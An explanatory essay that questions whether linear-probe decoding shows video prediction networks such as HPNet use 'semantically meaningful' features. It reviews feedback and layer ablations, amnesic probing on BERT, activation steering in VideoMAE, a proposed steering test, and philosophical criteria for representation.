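On KTH, PredRNN++ closes 92% of the gap in SSIM between PredNet and HPNet, but only 25% of the gap in decoding accuracy. If good predictions depended mainly on the kind of coding the classifier detects, PredRNN++ would probably predict much worse than it does. The comparison doesn't refute that dependence, because the decoding scores come from feedforward features in HPNet and recurrent outputs in the other two models, and other units in PredRNN++ might have scored higher.

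Three models are too few to establish a correlation. The correlation between the KTH scores in the table is 0.74, but with three points it would have to exceed 0.997 to be significant at the 5% level. Two unrelated rankings of three models have a one-in-six chance of being identical.

The models also differ in how many frames they process at once, which could affect both scores. Going from single frames to blocks of five raised HPNet's SSIM on KTH by 0.181, more than ten times its lead over PredRNN++. Qiu and colleagues call the block-based recurrent layer a key factor in HPNet's long-range prediction. With blocks of five, HPNet predicts 20 frames in only four steps, so errors have fewer chances to build up. Better prediction could also improve decoding, because the scores come from dead reckoning, when a sharper predicted video makes the action easier to recognise.

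A more basic problem is that, according to the published equations, the top module's features, $R_4$, feed into nothing. Replacing them with random numbers would leave every predicted frame unchanged. The network therefore can't use the activity behind the 63% score, though it could still use information about the action in $R_3$, where accuracy was 57%.

A label such as "jogging" may also add little to the prediction of the next frame once the network has encoded the person's position, speed and stage in the stride. A probe could decode the label only because it correlates with speed and posture, which do matter for prediction.

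### Removing feedback

Klavinskis-Whiting and colleagues trained a stack of three recurrent groups on wildlife films, then removed the connections from higher groups to lower ones to test what this feedback does. They used the digit test described earlier, in which a linear decoder names a handwritten digit after up to ten frames of random noise. Without the feedback, accuracy was lower from a delay of three frames onwards (z = 6.54, p < 0.0001).

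They also tested whether the specific feedback weights mattered. At a delay of five frames, they shuffled a growing share of the weights, and accuracy fell until it was statistically indistinguishable from accuracy with no feedback (p = 0.62). Maintaining the digit therefore depended on the particular feedback weights the network had learned.

The researchers trained a new decoder for every delay and every shuffled network, because the way a network encodes the digit changes over time. Suppose one unit is active only for a "3", and the recurrent weights pass this activity to a different unit one frame later. A decoder that relies on the first unit will fail on the next frame, even though the network's state still identifies the digit. Removing feedback can change the encoding in the same way. A lower score from a fixed decoder could therefore mean either that the information was lost or that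 it was encoded differently.

But the network can't retrain its own output weights at each delay. It makes its predictions from the hidden units $h_t$ with the same weights $M$ and biases $c$ at every step:

$$y_t = M h_t + c$$

A new decoder can decode the digit even when it is in a form that $M$ ignores. The digit also couldn't have helped the network predict the next frame of noise, because each noise frame was random. The experiment shows what maintains the information about the digit, but it doesn't show that the network uses that information to predict frames.

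Klavinskis-Whiting and colleagues found that their network predicted frames better than a feedforward network or a recurrent one without separate groups. But they trained these networks separately, so the comparison doesn't isolate the use of remembered information. A more direct test would be to hide a moving object for five frames, then compare how well the network predicts its reappearance with and without feedback.

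Removing feedback might also disrupt the network generally, since it always had feedback during training. But the preferred direction for drifting gratings in the lowest group shifted by only 6.6 degrees on average, which is some evidence against this. The same group became less sensitive to the overall motion of plaids, which are patterns made of two gratings. This loss of sensitivity lends some support to Qiu and colleagues' idea that feedback can make low-level units sensitive to wider patterns, though here the feedback reaches the measured units directly, unlike in HPNet's $R_1$.

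### Removing whole layers

Oliu, Selva and Escalera (2017), in *Folded Recurrent Neural Networks for Future Video Prediction*, looked at the effect of removal on the predicted frames themselves. They built a predictor from gated recurrent units, a simpler relative of the LSTM, and gave each layer two functions:

$$h^l_t = F_l(h^{l-1}_t,\ h^l_{t-1}), \qquad h^{l-1}_t = B_l(h^l_t,\ h^{l-1}_{t-1})$$

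The forward function $F_l$ updates layer $l$ from the layer below as real frames come in. The backward function $B_l$ updates the layer below from layer $l$ to make a prediction. Both use the same stored states, so researchers can delete the deepest layers of a trained network and start the backward pass from a lower layer.

Their network had two convolutional layers and eight recurrent ones. On Moving MNIST, they predicted the same sequences repeatedly, each time with one fewer recurrent layer:

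| Recurrent layers left | Predicted motion |
|---|---|
| 8, 7 or 6 | Digits move in straight lines and bounce off the edges |
| 5 | Digits stop bouncing and leave the frame |
| 4 | Parts of a digit bounce while other parts carry on |
| 3 or 2 | Digits become distorted, but with two layers the general straight-line motion remains |
| 1 | Straight-line motion is lost |

Oliu and colleagues conclude that the lower layers handle simple motion and the higher ones add more complex behaviour. This is better evidence of use than a decoding score, because the predicted digits stop bouncing. However, the researchers judged the effect by looking at example sequences and did not measure how often each behaviour failed.

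The table also shows why it is risky to assign one behaviour to one layer. Bouncing disappears when the sixth layer is removed, but partly returns when the fifth is removed too. Oliu and colleagues explain that the fifth layer makes all parts of a digit move together, which probably prevents a bounce when only one part has reached the edge. The sixth layer then coordinates a bounce for the whole digit. If this is right, the sixth layer is necessary for bouncing only because the fifth would otherwise prevent it.

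Removing a layer removes all the information in it, so the experiment can't show which information the network was using. To find out, researchers need to remove the information about one property and leave the rest of the layer unchanged.

### Removing a decoded property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, developed a way to do this and tested it on the language model BERT. They train a linear probe for a property, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, and delete the directions in the activity that the probe uses. For a single direction, with $\hat{w}$ as the probe's weights scaled to length 1, the deletion is:

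$$h' = h - (h\cdot\hat{w})\,\hat{w}$$

They then train a new probe on what remains, delete its directions too, and repeat until a new probe does no better than always giving the most common label. Finally, they feed the altered activity to the rest of the network and measure how well it predicts words. As a control, they delete the same number of random directions. BERT's word-prediction accuracy was about 94% before any deletion.

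| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Word accuracy, property deleted | Word accuracy, random directions deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
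| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The probe detected the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always giving the most common answer, but deleting this information did not make word prediction worse. Deleting part-of-speech information (12 categories) made it worse by 32 percentage points, far more than deleting random directions did. So two properties can both be easy to decode even when the network depends on only one of them.

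Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of deleting a property. This is weak evidence because six properties are a small sample, as are three video predictors. The phrase boundaries are a stronger argument because they are a specific case in which the probe found information that the next stage of the network did not need.

Elazar and colleagues deleted the information just before the final prediction, so BERT might still have used phrase boundaries earlier. For the results in the table, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When they hid the word, as in BERT's training, deleting phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 1.5 points, slightly more than random deletion did. The result for grammatical relations is weaker evidence than it looks, because they deleted so many directions that accuracy would have collapsed whichever ones they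 chose.

Deletion can also remove more than the researchers intended. In a video predictor, removing "running" would probably remove some information about speed. Elazar and colleagues check for this by giving the network the true label again and retraining the later part. If performance recovers, losing the label is enough to explain the damage; otherwise, the deletion must have removed something else.

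The method needs some changes for a ConvLSTM, because deleting a property from the output $H_t$ leaves it in the memory $C_t$, which can restore it one step later. Feedback from other layers and each new frame can also restore it. Researchers would have to delete the property from both states in every layer, at every step of dead reckoning, and then measure the error in the predicted frames.

### Why deleting one direction is not enough

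Researchers often delete only the direction that the first probe used, but Jiang found that this didn't remove the information at all in small sequence models. In one model that tracked whether a string contained an odd or even number of ones, a probe scored 98.7% before the deletion and a newly trained one scored 98.8% afterwards. If a network still does its task after such a deletion, researchers may therefore wrongly conclude that it didn't need the information.

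Jiang explains this with a layer of two units that both store the same yes-or-no answer $y$, so $h = (y, y)$. Suppose the probe uses the first unit. Deleting that unit leaves $(0, y)$, and a new probe can read the answer from the second. The network's performance won't change if it relies on the second unit, even though it needs the answer, but will collapse if it relies on the first, even though the second still stores the answer.

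On the odd-or-even task and a six-class task, deleting one direction removed at most 4.9% of the models' accuracy. Jiang then kept deleting directions until new probes did no better than chance or 100 directions were gone. In nine of the ten combinations of model and task, this removed 78% to 98% of the accuracy above chance. Deleting the same number of random directions removed at most 4%. The models depended heavily on the information, although deleting only one direction had made it look irrelevant.

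One model was an exception. After Jiang deleted 23 directions, a new probe scored 51.4%, barely better than guessing, but the model still did the task well. This is hard to reconcile with Elazar and colleagues' view that a model can't use information if a probe for it scores at chance. The model may have used the information in a form that a linear probe couldn't detect.

Jiang also compared layers in two pretrained language models that had learned to track the nesting depth of brackets. In both, the probe was most accurate on the last layer, but deleting the probe's direction hurt performance most four layers earlier. In one model, the deletion lowered performance by 46 percentage points at that earlier layer and by less than one point at the last. Because each deletion removed only a single direction, these results measure how fragile each layer is, not how much the model depends on the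 information. Still, they are a reason not to assume that HPNet's upper modules matter most for prediction because they have the highest decoding accuracy.

A convolutional predictor probably has many copies of the same information, because it applies the same weights at every location. Speed, for example, might be decodable from the legs, the torso and the arms. Repeated deletion should remove these copies, but KTH may be too small for it, because a new probe could overfit and fall to chance on new people while the information is still there.

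### Steering a video model

An intervention can also add a property instead of removing it. Alam (2026) tried this with the video model VideoMAE in *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*. The work builds on Joseph and colleagues' finding that physical plausibility becomes decodable partway through such networks.

Alam trained a linear probe to distinguish physically possible events from impossible ones. Its accuracy was highest at layer 5, where it reached 70.1%. Alam then scaled the probe's weights to length 1 and added $\alpha$ times the result to that layer's activity. The probe's estimated probability that an event was impossible was 1.0 at $\alpha = 5$ and essentially zero at $\alpha = -5$. Alam concludes that the model's physical reasoning is "not only readable, but also directly steerable".

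The experiment doesn't support this conclusion, because the judgement comes from the probe. If $f$ is the average activity in the layer, the probe's score is $s = w\cdot f + b$. After steering, it becomes:

$$s' = w\cdot\left(f + \alpha\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert}\right) + b = s + \alpha\lVert w\rVert$$

The score must rise when $\alpha$ is positive and fall when it is negative. This would happen with any linear probe, even one trained on random labels, whether or not the network used the direction.

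Alam also added the same vector at each of the other layers. It changed the probe's answers when added at layers 0 to 5 but not at layers 6 to 11, which Alam takes as evidence that the relevant representation is in layer 5 or earlier. But the probe reads layer 5, which the network computes before layers 6 to 11, so changes to those later layers couldn't have affected the probe wherever the representation was.

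The results for layers 0 to 4 are more informative because they show that the change persists through the layers in between. Adding random vectors of the same length would show whether this is specific to the probe's direction. To test whether the change affects what the model predicts will happen, researchers would need to examine the video it produces. Alam used VideoMAE only to encode videos and left turning the altered activity back into video to future work.

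### Turning a walker into a runner

A recurrent frame predictor is a better subject for steering because it already produces video. None of the experiments above changes a decoded action in such a network and checks the predicted frames, but the test would be fairly simple:

1. Run KTH clips of the training people through a frozen predictor. Find the average difference between its states for running and for walking, comparing clips of the same person in the same setting so that clothing and background largely cancel out.
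2. Give the predictor 20 real frames of a new person walking.
3. Add the running-minus-walking difference to its recurrent output and memory. Using the natural difference makes it less likely that the change will push the network into a state it never normally reaches.
4. Let the network predict the next 20 frames from its own output.
5. Measure the person's speed and stride in those frames with a separate program that tracks the body. The original probe shouldn't be the judge.
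6. Repeat the test with random changes of similar size, and with the difference between two outfits.

In HPNet, the change would have to be in the recurrent outputs or the features of the lower three modules, since nothing in $R_4$ can reach the frames. As Truong notes in a summary of earlier work, a good intervention changes one intended factor, leaves the rest as intact as possible, and tests a prediction about the direction of the effect. The possible results here are easy to tell apart:

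| What the predicted frames show | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The person starts to run, in the same clothes and place | The network uses this information to predict the gait |
| The person moves faster but keeps a walking stride | The change affects speed, not the type of movement |
| The person dissolves into a blur, as with random changes | The change has disrupted the network generally |
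| The person keeps walking normally | The network ignores this information or has other copies of it |

If the predicted person keeps walking, researchers could copy the entire state from a running clip and then narrow down which part matters. In one of Jiang's language models, copying a layer's whole activity at one position from one run of the model to another restored about 97% of the difference in the output, even though deleting single directions there had almost no effect. If copying the entire state still didn't make the predicted person run, the network must be relying on the input frames.

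### What "learned meaning" would require

Neuroscientists, who train linear classifiers on brain activity, have faced the same problem for longer. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) criticise what they call the decoder's dictum, the idea that being able to decode information from brain activity is strong evidence that the activity represents it. They take a representation to be an internal state that carries information and has a role in the system because of that information, whereas decoding tests only whether the information is there.

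Supporters of the dictum reasonably argue that if a linear classifier can extract a property, the next neuron could too, because a neuron can compute something like a weighted sum of its inputs. Ritchie and colleagues reply that linear classifiers are "informationally greedy", meaning that they exploit any difference that separates the conditions, including ones the brain doesn't use. In one brain-scanning study, classifiers decoded visual motion with 86% accuracy from V1, the first visual area of the cortex, but with 65% accuracy from V5/MT, the area that specialises in motion.

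The argument for linear classifiers is even weaker for convolutional predictors. A probe of a flattened layer adds up activity from the whole image, while a unit in HPNet's next module receives input from only a 3 by 3 grid of locations. An action can therefore be linearly decodable from the whole layer even though no single unit in the next module could compute it in one step.

Ritchie and colleagues don't think a link with behaviour is enough to show that the brain uses the decoded information either. Activity in V1 can predict whether someone sees a visual illusion, but this may be because early processing affects later areas that determine what the person reports. For a video predictor, the equivalent would be finding that the network predicts frames better in clips where it codes the action more clearly. A large, sharply visible person in a clip might improve both, even if the network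 didn't use the action information.

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes three criteria for representation that apply naturally to video predictors. A system's activity must carry information about a property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and the activity must be able to misrepresent the property. A probe addresses the first criterion, and an intervention on the predicted frames addresses the second.

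The possibility of error matters because many things carry information. Smoke, for example, carries information about fire (*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, 2024). On the philosopher Fred Dretske's account, a state carries the information that something is true only if it is true. A representation, unlike information in this sense, can be false. If HPNet's activity means something like "this person is running", there should be cases where it means this but the person is walking.

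Researchers could look for such cases among the clips that a probe gets wrong. Suppose the probe labels a walking clip as running. If the network then predicts a walking person, the error is probably in the probe. If it predicts a running person, the error is probably in the network's state. The steering experiment would create this second kind of error deliberately, by giving the network a running state after it had received frames of someone walking.

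Philosophers disagree about whether error should be a criterion for representation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that it shouldn't, because representation and misrepresentation alone explain neither success nor failure. The paper also objects to tying the criteria to a particular task, since this makes claims about what a network represents less general. For HPNet, these disputes matter less than the requirement that the network use what the probe finds, which the published decoding experiments do not test under either account.

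Qiu and colleagues have therefore not shown enough to call the learned features "semantically meaningful". That claim requires evidence that the network uses the features and that they represent actions, not just speed or posture. If a network used its "running" activity only to move pixels faster, it would be using the activity, but the activity would be better described as representing speed.

Decoding can still be useful. Ritchie and colleagues think it can provide good evidence when researchers combine it with other findings. It can also reveal information that simpler measures miss. In an early brain-scanning study that they describe, classifiers detected information about faces outside the area that researchers had thought specialised in them. Elazar and colleagues use an ordinary probe as the first step of their method. In a layer with thousands of units, the probe gives researchers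 a direction to delete or change, which they would otherwise have to find by trial and error.
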